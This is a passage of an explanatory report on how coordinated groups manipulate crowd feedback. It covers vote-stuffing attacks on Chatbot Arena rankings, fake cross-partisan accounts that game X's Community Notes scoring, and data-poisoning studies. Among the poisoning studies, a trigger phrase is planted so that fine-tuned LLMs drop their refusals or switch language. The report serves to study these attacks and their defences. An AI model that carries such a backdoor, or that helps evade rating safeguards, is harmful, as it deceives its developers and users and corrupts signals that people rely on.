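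With 20,000 votes, about 1.3 per cent of the total, this method raised the target models by about ten places on average. Voting only in the target's own battles raised them by four. Both figures are for an attacker who always knows which models are answering. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, one target still rose four to six places. It rose five or six places when it never appeared in a battle.

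Min and colleagues write that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's ranking, and many people cite their paper for this finding, but the ten-place gains they report took 20,000 votes. They count every battle as a vote, whereas Huang and colleagues count only battles in which the attacker recognised the target model.

Min and colleagues also tested whether honest votes cast during the attack would undo the damage. Adding 100,000 of them, five times as many as the attacker's, lowered the target by only about one place. The new votes mostly agreed with the 1.5 million already there and increased the honest total by less than 7 per cent. A surge of honest votes does little when the existing total is large and the attack exploits narrow gaps between models.

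In a more realistic test with 25 models and 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to identify the models from their answers. The two versions of the method raised the targets by about five and three places on average. Neither study shows what would have happened on the live site, where the operators might have noticed the attack. Huang and colleagues, who worked with those operators, report that at the time they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

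### Gaining rank through new models or chosen questions

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a simpler voting rule on about 100,000 released votes. The attacker votes for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models. Raising a model two or three places took less than 2 per cent of the votes. With 10 per cent, some models rose 15 places.

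Attackers can also manipulate a ranking by adding models instead of votes. Suppose model A usually beats model C, and model B beats C less often. Adding ten copies of C then gives A more extra wins than B. In the experiments, this usually raised the target model by one to seven places, though one model rose from 19th to fourth. This works because the ranking, like standard RLHF, in effect uses the Borda count, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

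A third method needs no false votes. If a model is unusually good at Amharic, its supporters can ask all their questions in Amharic and vote sincerely for the better answer, without knowing which model wrote it. A filter for implausible votes would probably miss them, because they are plausible for questions in that language. The site could limit the effect by giving each language a fixed weight, but it would then have to do the same for every subject on which models differ.

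Companies can also gain an advantage within the rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to publish. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent random errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A larger number of honest votes would reduce those errors, so wide participation does help here.

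### Defences and their price

Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

$$\lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ the number allowed per account, $c_{\text{account}}$ the price of an account, $c_{\text{action}}$ the price of each action and $c_{\text{detector}}$ the one-off cost of learning to recognise the models. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free. The total is then about $440, nearly all of it for collecting sample answers.

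Moving Claude from fifth to first took 206,000 prompts. If accounts cost a dollar each, a limit of 100 prompts per account would add $2,060 to the cost of the attack. People in the dataset cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so an attacker who wanted every account to match that average would need about 59,000 accounts. These would cost about $59,000, which is expensive for a prankster but not for a company whose sales depend on the ranking.

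Refusing repeated prompts would force an attacker to prepare for new ones, but this may cost far less than Huang and colleagues estimate. They put the cost of preparing to recognise models from a new prompt at about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. However, Min and colleagues trained a program that also worked on prompts it had never seen, identifying the right model out of 25 about 79 per cent of the time. An attacker with such a program would pay for training only once.

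Both teams tested a statistical check that calculates how likely an account's votes would be if an ordinary user had cast them. It flags the account if its votes are less likely than 99 per cent of simulated histories. It would also flag about 1 per cent of honest users, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 people in the dataset. The check caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles, as ordinary voters tend to do.

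Huang and colleagues found that the site could catch these imitators by adding random noise to the scores it publishes, because an attacker who copied the altered ranking would stand out, but honest readers would also see a less accurate ranking. In tests by Min and colleagues, an attacker who made about 20 per cent of votes look normal cut the detection rate to 20 per cent and lost less than 15 per cent of the gain in rank.

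Min and colleagues tried two more defences. Suspending accounts that abstained 100 times in a row removed 80 per cent of the gain from an attack that relied on abstaining, but an attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random instead. They also discarded results in which a model lost although past votes gave it more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, but the better attacks still gained six or seven places. This filter also throws away honest votes, since a model with a 70 per cent chance of winning should still lose 30 per cent of the time.

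### What the operator has changed

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The May 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* names Sybil attacks as a concern. At that time, the site checked for bots at every chat and vote, limited daily votes from each IP address, removed very common prompts, and delayed publication to give staff time to deal with problems. It was also planning to add optional logins.

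In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The stated aim was to remove arbitrary votes, which are easier to spot than votes that follow a plan. Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, and the rankings barely moved. There may have been little manipulation, or the filters may have missed it.

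Two later changes affect who gets to vote. Members of a chat community could previously vote on videos made from other people's prompts, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can. A group can therefore no longer vote together on one comparison, though its members can still write their own prompts. Since May, Arena has also counted votes from the 10 per cent of ordinary chats that it turns into battles. This brings in votes from people who came to use a chatbot rather than to rank one, and Arena had to correct for a bias towards models from the same company as the one the person had been talking to.

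Arena's newer ranking of AI agents uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. These take more effort to fake than a vote, but someone with many accounts could still fake them.

Other changes could make manipulation easier. In 2025 the site usually tested a model until it had 3,000 votes, but Arena's April 2026 policy allows it to list a model after 1,000 if the score is stable. A group could supply a tenth of those 1,000 with 100 votes, whereas it would need about 8,600 to supply a tenth of the total for a model with 77,509 honest votes. New models may also appear in more battles than others, so an attacker would need to submit fewer prompts to find them. The policy no longer lists the site's security measures.

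The stakes have since grown. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion and reported tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also sells companies analyses based on its users' feedback. Arena now offers free accounts on its home page. Logins may not have reduced participation much, since the podcast Latent Space credits sign-in and saved chat histories with keeping people on the site.

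### When more participants help

New participants make a service safer if they rate the subjects that a group is likely to target. Suppose 10,000 honest ratings are spread evenly over 100 subjects. Each subject has 100 honest ratings, and a group needs 60 of its own to reach the 37.5 per cent threshold. If new users double the number of honest ratings but also add 300 subjects, each subject has 50 honest ratings and is easier to capture, because a group needs only 30.

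Dividing the same votes into more rankings has a similar effect. In November 2025, Arena introduced a ranking for expert questions that uses 5.5 per cent of all prompts. Other things being equal, a group needs about one eighteenth as many votes to hold a given share of this ranking as of the overall one, although its members must write questions that count as expert. Small rankings are useful to readers who care about law or medicine. Instead of abolishing them, a developer can wait for more ratings before publishing a score or training on a subject, or combine closely related subjects.

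Choosing raters at random can limit a group's influence more than inviting everyone to rate. In the election example, the group supplies 83 per cent of the ratings because all its members rate answers on the same subject. If the developer instead asks 10,000 users, picked at random from the whole service, to judge answers about the election, about five of them will belong to the group. Even if all five reply and only 2 per cent of the honest users do, the honest users will supply 200 ratings and the group's share will be about 2.4 per cent.

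Those users will know less about the election than the people who asked about it. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, a group needs 17 per cent of the judgments to win, which is still far more than 2.4 per cent. Assigning tasks to paid raters at random works the same way. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that often match tasks to people's skills instead of assigning them at random, which can improve accuracy but leaves fewer people to choose from. A dishonest collector who controls the assignments can also steer honest answers.

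Random selection doesn't solve the problem of fake accounts, because the developer selects accounts rather than people. If the group had 50,000 fake accounts, about 476 would be among the 10,000 selected. If all of those replied and 2 per cent of the selected honest users did, the group would again supply 71 per cent of the ratings.

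## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

A developer can also limit a group's influence by looking at who agrees with whom. A *bridging rule* is a combining rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, so a large group of like-minded people can't win on numbers alone. The best documented example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes, which are short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring and test attacks on it.

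Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes up to January 2025 in *Gaming Consensus*. About 60 per cent of the ratings were favourable, but only 7.9 per cent of the notes had qualified for display.

### How the rule scores a note

Raters choose "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then looks for numbers that predict these ratings as closely as possible. The predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$ is

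$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The overall mean $\mu$ is the same for everyone. The rater's term $i_u$ is high for people who call most notes helpful. The last part is the product of the rater's viewpoint score $f_u$ and the note's viewpoint score $f_n$, which is positive when both have the same sign. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's own score and the one that matters for display.

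X's software calculates a viewpoint score for each rater from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. Raters who tend to agree get similar scores, and those who tend to disagree get scores with opposite signs. In practice, the scores mostly follow political orientation.

The software fits all these numbers together, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the note's term is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint scores (0.15 against 0.03). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the software therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoints. The note's term becomes large only if people like the note for reasons other than a shared viewpoint.

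X normally displays a note when its term exceeds 0.40. According to Selvam and colleagues, the threshold rises to 0.50 if many raters attach criticisms such as unreliable sources. In some cases, a note already displayed stays up until its term falls below 0.39.

As an example, suppose the overall mean and every rater's term are 0.17, the average that Selvam and colleagues used. A "Helpful" rating then leaves $1 - 0.17 - 0.17 = 0.66$ to be fitted by the note's term and the viewpoint product, and a "Not Helpful" rating leaves −0.34. If we plot these remainders against raters' viewpoints and fit a straight line, the note's term is the line's height at viewpoint zero.

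| Ratings on the note | "Helpful" overall | Note's term | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 raters at viewpoint +0.5 approve, 10 at −0.5 disapprove | 90% | 0.16 | No |
| 100 raters at +0.5 approve, nobody else rates | 100% | 0.29 | No |
| 50 raters at each viewpoint, 80% of each side approve | 80% | 0.46 | Yes |

In the first row, the line runs from −0.34 on one side to 0.66 on the other and crosses the middle at 0.16. Adding another thousand supporters at +0.5 would not move the line. In the second row, all the ratings sit at one point, so many lines fit equally well, and the one with the lowest penalty is chosen. That line has a steep slope and a note's term of only 0.29. The first and third rows leave the penalties out. Including them at their typical strength changes the results to about 0.19 and 0.42 but does not change the decisions.

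### Faking agreement

A group can get around the rule by making its accounts appear to disagree. Selvam and colleagues describe a two-stage method. First, some accounts rate many unrelated notes as left-leaning raters would, and others rate them as right-leaning raters would, until the software gives the accounts viewpoint scores on both sides. Then all the accounts rate the target note "Helpful".

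The first stage requires knowing how a person with an account's intended viewpoint would rate each note. X publishes ratings with a 48-hour delay, so the researchers trained a small model to predict a note's scores from its text. They then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 random notes, aiming for viewpoints spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The accounts' viewpoint scores ended up between about −0.4 and 0.4.

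In the second stage, the researchers took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each one would need to pass the threshold. The table shows the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

| Note's term before the attack | Attackers' viewpoints between −0.4 and 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
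| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the 10.7 per cent figure, but that figure assumes more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached, so the 7.0 per cent figure matches the simulation better. The attack works mainly on notes fairly close to the threshold, and it could not push any note with a term below −0.05 past it.

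Ten accounts would supply a quarter of the ratings on a note with 30 honest ones, though they make up less than a thousandth of one per cent of X's million or so raters.

### How a "Not Helpful" rating can raise the score

The straight line also explains why, oddly, a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a note's term. Suppose 20 people with viewpoints of −0.5 all rate a note "Helpful", and then someone at −1 rates it "Not Helpful". The new point is low and far to the left, so the line tilts down on the left and rises at viewpoint zero, where the software reads off the note's term.

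With penalties of typical strength, the note's term rises from 0.24 to 0.27. If the same person had rated it "Helpful", the term would barely have changed. The effect occurs only when the existing raters have similar viewpoints and the newcomer is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues say that such cases are rare. X also requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side before it displays a note, so a group could not publish a note with this trick alone.

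### The cost of an attack and X's defences

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of getting one note displayed as

$$C = c_m + n_v\,n_a\,c_a + n_v\,c_v$$

where $c_m$ is the cost of training the prediction model, $n_v$ the number of ratings needed, $n_a$ the number of accounts needed to cast each rating, $c_a$ the cost of an account and $c_v$ the cost of a rating. Training costs almost nothing. An account needs a verified phone number, at about $3 a month, and a rating takes ten seconds of work, worth about five cents. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost $30.50.

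That estimate is probably too low for a first attack. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate, and the estimate leaves out the ratings needed to establish their viewpoints. At five cents a rating, 100 preparatory ratings from each of ten accounts would add $50. The accounts could then attack other notes, though each reuse makes them easier to catch.

Selvam and colleagues favour random selection as a defence. If only a random 1 per cent of raters could judge each note, a group would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten of them chosen, and the cost of its accounts would rise from $30 to $3,000. X has adopted a milder version. Anyone can still rate any note, but the software also calculates a score from only the ratings that X requested, for example through notifications. If the two scores differ too much, X does not display the note. The hundredfold increase comes from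 the cost formula, not from a test of X's filter.

X had other safeguards that the calculations left out:

- It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes in unusually similar ways, and can drop their ratings. This is the most direct defence against a group that reuses its accounts.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters and holds back notes that then score too low.
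- It requires "Helpful" ratings from both sides, which a group with faked viewpoints already supplies.

Honest raters may also vote a bad note down once it appears, although some readers will have seen it by then. The published percentages therefore describe the central formula and probably overstate what ten accounts could do on the live site today. But some of the researchers' choices understate the danger, such as adding ratings one at a time instead of searching for the best combination. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, which helped them put defences in place before publication but also means that much of the evidence about the system's safety comes from people who run it.

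### Why hiding a note can take very few ratings

A group must fake support from both sides to get a note displayed, but it only has to spoil the support from one side to keep the note hidden. For the earlier note with 50 raters on each side, 80 per cent of whom approve, nine "Not Helpful" ratings from one side would bring its term just below 0.40, leaving the penalties aside.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 raters are on one side and ten on the other, again with 80 per cent approval on both. Two more "Not Helpful" ratings from the smaller side are enough, although 78 per cent of all raters still approve. The group supplies 2 per cent of all ratings on the note, but 17 per cent of those from the smaller side. The group's power depends mostly on that second share, which can be large when few people from one side have rated the note.

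*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the suppression of helpful notes by running X's published code on invented ratings, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes in each dataset. The researchers assigned each note a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint so they could check whether the software displayed the right ones. Coordinated raters rated honestly unless a helpful note leaned towards the viewpoint they opposed, in which case they reversed their rating.

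When these raters made up about 20 per cent of the total, the software hid all the helpful notes they targeted and displayed the other notes about as often as before. When honest raters were more polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, a group making up as little as 5 per cent of all raters could suppress 90 per cent of its targets. Without any manipulation, the software still hid 30 to 40 per cent of helpful notes, even under favourable conditions.

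A second kind of bad rater marked down helpful notes of every leaning. When these made up about 12 per cent of raters, only unhelpful notes appeared. X's code has a filter that removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final decisions. It worked while bad raters were few, but once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings matched those decisions and the filter stopped removing them.

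In this simulation, the group's members rated notes at random, so 20 per cent of raters supplied about 20 per cent of the ratings on a typical note. On X, 20 per cent of raters would be more than 200,000 people. But real raters can choose which notes to rate, so a far smaller group could supply that share of the ratings on one note. The simulation is therefore little help in estimating how many people it takes to hide one note. It is more informative about what happens when a substantial part of the whole community rates dishonestly.

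### Replaying the ratings without the most active people

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, took all 184 million real ratings from January 2021 to December 2025, removed those by the most active raters and ran X's code again. This replay shows how the decisions depend on those raters, whatever their motives were.

About 20 per cent of raters had given 80 per cent of the ratings. Removing the ten most active raters hid 4,587 of the 152,565 notes on display, or 3 per cent. It also changed the status of 7,768 notes that the software had classed as unhelpful. When the researchers removed 10,000 raters, the overlap between the old and new sets of unhelpful notes fell to 69 per cent. The paper gives those 10,000 as 0.007 per cent of the 1.3 million raters, but they were about 0.8 per cent.

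Nudo and colleagues write that a few dozen very active users often determine which notes appear. It is remarkable that ten people could affect thousands of notes, but 97 per cent of displayed notes stayed up without their ratings. Some of the changes may also have little to do with who these people were, because removing any large batch of ratings would push some borderline notes across the threshold. Removing the same number of ratings from randomly chosen people would show how much of the effect was specific to the most active raters.

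The researchers also estimated political leanings from how people rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth of raters had more extreme leanings than the rest, shifted towards the Republican side. They also repeatedly rated notes about the same authors. This doesn't show that they were working together, but a group could gain influence by rating far more than other people do. X's check on the top 0.1 per cent, about 1,300 people, partly addresses this.

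### Campaigns on the live site

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found what may be the first documented political manipulation of Community Notes. It reported that five accounts worked together during Britain's 2024 election to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

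The evidence of coordination came from the accounts' notes and votes. They regularly added notes saying "No Note Needed" to the posts they were protecting, sometimes in identical words. They also voted against 97 per cent of the corrective notes on those posts. That percentage measures their consistency, but their influence on any one note would have depended on how many other people rated it, especially people on their own side.

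An unusually high proportion of the notes they opposed later disappeared. Indicator took this as a sign that even a small group can be fairly effective. However, notes often disappear without any known campaign. Chuai and colleagues studied 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2 per cent later lost that status. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential people were more likely to lose it. Ratings surged after a note appeared, and raters whose views differed from the note writer's became more negative.

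Many of the 84 posts might therefore have lost their notes anyway, because ordinary Conservative supporters would have seen the notes and voted against them. The five accounts may also have concentrated on notes that were already likely to be removed. Rerunning the scoring without their ratings, as Nudo and colleagues did for the most active users, would show which notes were removed because of those ratings. It would not show who ran the accounts, which Indicator did not know, or whether the party was involved. Some of the group's objections were also reasonable, so perhaps a few of the notes should have been removed.

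A campaign on the messaging service Telegram was more open. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's own X posts as unhelpful. The note, which corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had qualified for display about three hours after a volunteer proposed it, but lost that status about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests by this channel and another. The campaign was certainly planned, but it is unknown how many subscribers took part or what effect they had on the note.

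### Is bridging still better than a plain majority?

Defenders of bridging can reply that simply counting votes is worse. The pilot version of Community Notes chose the notes with the most "Helpful" ratings, whoever gave them. According to Mohammadi (2026), the programme switched to bridging because this left it open to partisan rating. In the worked example, a majority vote would have displayed the note that 90 people on one side liked and all ten on the other rejected.

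This reply is convincing when a group wants to promote something. A party's supporters can easily recruit a thousand real people who share their views, but the bridging rule gives those thousand little more power than a hundred. Even a group with fake accounts must also build false histories for them. The reply is much weaker when a group wants to hide something, because people on one side can block a note that most raters support.

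Requiring agreement also has a drawback when nobody cheats. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes and compared the scoring with political divisions in 13 countries. They concluded that the system does too little about the most divisive posts. If one side firmly believes a false claim, people on that side are unlikely to approve a note correcting it.

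In a recent example from the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it checked on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Bridging is unlikely to be the only reason, since a post also goes uncorrected if nobody writes a note or too few people rate the note.

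Whether these failures matter more than the ones bridging prevents depends on what the ratings are for. A missing note leaves a false post uncorrected, while a false note makes X appear to endorse its claim. A rule that often produces no note may be reasonable for a platform whose main concern is avoiding false corrections, but a developer who needs a label for every item can less easily accept missing ones.

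The rule would also be hard to apply to chatbot feedback. Notes in Nudo and colleagues' data averaged about 84 ratings each, and the software had a record of each rater's earlier votes. A chatbot's answer usually gets one rating at most. A developer would have to show the same answers to many people and keep enough of each person's ratings to estimate their viewpoint.

### Notes written by AI

Since late 2025, X has let approved AI systems write notes, though people still rate the notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026. AI systems wrote 7.4 per cent of the notes but 13.9 per cent of those that qualified for display. Their notes qualified 18.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for notes by people. The gap was wider on political subjects, where 15.8 per cent of AI notes qualified and 5.7 per cent of notes by people did.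 Part of the gap may be due to which posts the AI systems chose, but they seem able to write corrections that people on both sides accept, which reduces one drawback of bridging.

AI's share of Community Notes has grown quickly. According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write half of all notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X therefore has much more influence than before over which posts get a proposed correction and how it is worded, although raters can still reject its notes.

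More notes could make each one easier to manipulate, because each would get fewer ratings from volunteers. In *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) treat raters' attention as the scarce resource. Their system limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on its past success, and rejects weak drafts before they reach raters.

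AI-written notes may also help, because R Street Institute calculated that AI writers used 304 ratings for each note that qualified for display, compared with 908 for human writers. If X directed the spared ratings to notes with few raters, especially ones with few from one side, those notes would be harder for groups to manipulate. X lets AI developers submit notes automatically but, according to Selvam and colleagues, offers no public equivalent for ratings. A group that wants AI to do its rating must therefore run it through accounts that pass for ordinary volunteers.

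## When honest data dilutes manipulation and when it does not

A developer that gets only one rating per answer may still hope that a coordinated group's ratings will have little effect among a much larger number of honest ones. *Dilution* means weakening the effect of manipulated data by adding honest data.

People use "dilution" for two different claims. One is that a group with a smaller share of the training data has less effect. The other is that a fixed number of poisoned examples has less effect once the developer adds *clean data*, meaning training examples that nobody has manipulated. The claims are not equivalent, even though adding clean data always lowers the group's overall share. Suppose a group has submitted 200 ratings of answers about a rare disease, and the developer then collects 100,000 ratings of cooking advice. The group's share of all ratings falls sharply, but its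 share of the ratings about the disease stays the same.

### How large a share a group needs

Hardt and colleagues worked out how a group's influence on a company's classifier depends on the group's share of the users whose data trains it. Each user supplies one example, so the group's share of users is also its share of training examples. The members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual formatting symbol in a résumé, and attach the label they want. They succeed if the classifier later gives that label to other people's résumés when the symbol is added to them.

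An ideal classifier gives each input the label that most often goes with it in the training data. When an input contains the signal, the outcome is therefore like a vote between the group's examples and any honest examples that happen to contain the same signal. If the group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, its success rate is at least

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

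Here $\xi$ is the fraction of honest examples that already contain the signal. The strength of the competing answer, $\Delta$, is the largest lead that any other label has over the group's label among those examples. It is 1 if they all have the same competing label, and 0 if the group's label is already the most common.

Suppose, for example, that there are a million honest résumés, 100 of which contain the symbol, all with a competing label. A group adds 1,000 résumés with the symbol. The fraction $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the number of honest résumés per group résumé, which is 1,000. Multiplying by $\xi = 0.0001$ gives 0.1 honest résumés with the symbol per group résumé, so the group is sure of at least 90 per cent success. The group does worst when its 1,000 résumés are all different and each of the 100 honest résumés with the symbol matches a different one and cancels it out.

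The table shows the share that guarantees 90 per cent success when $\Delta = 1$.

| Honest examples that contain the signal | Group's share of all examples | Group's share of examples with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% |

The required share of examples with the signal stays the same even when the required share of all examples varies by a factor of 500. Smaller groups may also succeed, because the formula gives only a guaranteed minimum.

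Honest résumés dilute the group's only if they contain the symbol. If the company adds another million résumés from the same population, about 100 more will contain the symbol, and the guarantee drops from 90 to 80 per cent. If none of the new résumés contains it, the guarantee stays at 90 per cent, even though the group's share of the data has halved.

A group that cannot change labels needs more members, because it can only add its signal to examples that already have the label it wants. Its guarantee depends on $p$, the lowest probability of that label for any honest input. If the signal appears in one honest example in 10,000 and $p = 0.1$, the group needs 0.9 per cent of the data, compared with 0.1 per cent for a group that can change labels. If some honest inputs never have the label it wants, there is no guarantee.

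Making a classifier ignore something is much harder than teaching it a rare signal. Suppose a group wants a hiring classifier to disregard years of experience. Let $\tau$ measure how much the probabilities of the labels change, on average, when that information is hidden. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for an ideal classifier is then

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau$$

If hiding the information changes the probabilities by 10 percentage points, the group needs two thirds of the data to guarantee 90 per cent success. Even if the change is only one point, the group needs about 17 per cent of the data. It can't avoid needing this much by choosing something rare, because honest examples throughout the data show the connection it wants to erase.

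### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues trained a small language model on 25,000 of 29,783 real résumés to predict up to ten skills for each person. The group inserted a small dash character found in no other résumé after every 20 words. To measure the group's success, the researchers inserted the same dash in the remaining résumés and checked the model's predictions.

When members could change both the text and the label, they consistently controlled the predictions by altering well under 0.5 per cent of the training data (fewer than 125 résumés). When they could change only the text, they needed to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target label. That was 1 per cent of the whole dataset for database administrators but 5 per cent for software developers, who were much more common. Even then, the model only added the target to its list of skills, and the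 group could not reliably make it the top prediction.

When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the labels with random ones, the text-only strategy became much better at controlling the top prediction. Careless contributors can therefore help a group here too, by weakening the honest evidence against it. Training the model for longer also helped the group, as the theory would suggest, because it brought the model closer to the ideal classifier.

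These experiments assume that every member follows the instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé test with members who made mistakes. A group with 0.5 per cent of the data succeeded nearly every time when no one made mistakes, but less than 60 per cent of the time when many members inserted the wrong character and used a random label. Mistakes in the text alone lowered the success rate of a group of that size much less.

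A group with 0.25 per cent of the data and a 10 per cent error rate did better than one twice its size with a 40 per cent error rate. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, the smaller group supplied about 45 correct examples and 5 wrong ones, while the larger supplied about 60 correct and 40 wrong. The larger group did worse despite having more correct examples, so its faulty ones, which looked similar but had random labels, must have interfered. Such errors may protect a developer against a loosely organised campaign of volunteers, but they offer little protection against one person who runs hundreds of fake accounts from the same script.

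*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where several groups act at once. Groups that plant the same label on the same signal combine their strength, groups with unrelated signals each act alone, and groups that want different labels for the same signal obstruct one another. Suppose three groups each supply 300 examples, and any signal they choose also appears in 400 honest examples with a competing label. If the groups share a signal and a label, their label wins by 900 to 400. If they use separate signals, or want different labels for the same signal, each group's label loses to the honest one by 300 to 400.

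Battiloro and colleagues calculated guarantees for four groups that together held 40 per cent of the data. The average guaranteed success rate was 97 per cent when the groups were of similar size and wanted the same label, but close to zero when they wanted different labels. The guarantees held for nearly all the classifiers the researchers then trained on edited data. But real groups rarely hold close to 40 per cent of a large dataset, and a developer can't count on rival groups choosing the same signal, since each group does better with its own.

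### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The classifier theory suggests that clean data without the signal should make no difference. The largest test of this idea used text rather than labels. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers commonly do, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

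The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so making their share about 20 times smaller did not protect the largest model. The two smaller sizes were also vulnerable when the researchers halved or doubled the clean text.

A real model needs enough examples of a pattern to learn it, even if no honest example contradicts it. The formula for an ideal classifier omits this requirement. For a trigger that never appears in honest data, $\xi$ is zero, and the formula would guarantee success with a single poisoned example, yet the attack with 100 documents failed. A group that uses a unique trigger therefore needs a minimum number of examples rather than a minimum share of the data.

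Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

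However, the design of the fine-tuning test limits what we can conclude from it about dilution. The clean data included harmful requests that the model refused, but always exactly as many as there were poisoned examples. A run with 200 poisoned examples had 200 of these honest refusals, whether it had 1,000 or 100,000 ordinary, harmless instruction examples. The test therefore shows that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute the attack, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer added thousands of honest refusals, or honest examples that contained the trigger.

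The timing of clean data also matters. In another test, Souly and colleagues taught a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it on clean text alone. The attack almost always worked at first, but it slowly weakened during the clean training. How fast it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, though they tried too few mixtures to explain why. They did not test whether the behaviours would survive all the later stages that a commercial model goes through.

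*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing clean data into a poisoned fine-tuning set can weaken an attack, but only if the developer has enough data it can trust.

### When clean data strengthens the attack

Adding clean data can even make a planted behaviour stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) named this effect after homeopathy, whose followers believe diluting a remedy strengthens it.

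Clarke and colleagues' main experiment relies on the fact that a language model trained on another's output can pick up the other's habits, even from text that doesn't show them, provided that both started as the same model. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, whether or not the question mentioned Michael.

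Next, they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned somebody else or nobody. Longer training did not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

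Clarke and colleagues found the effect in other kinds of data:

| Poisoned data | Planted behaviour | Without added clean data | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
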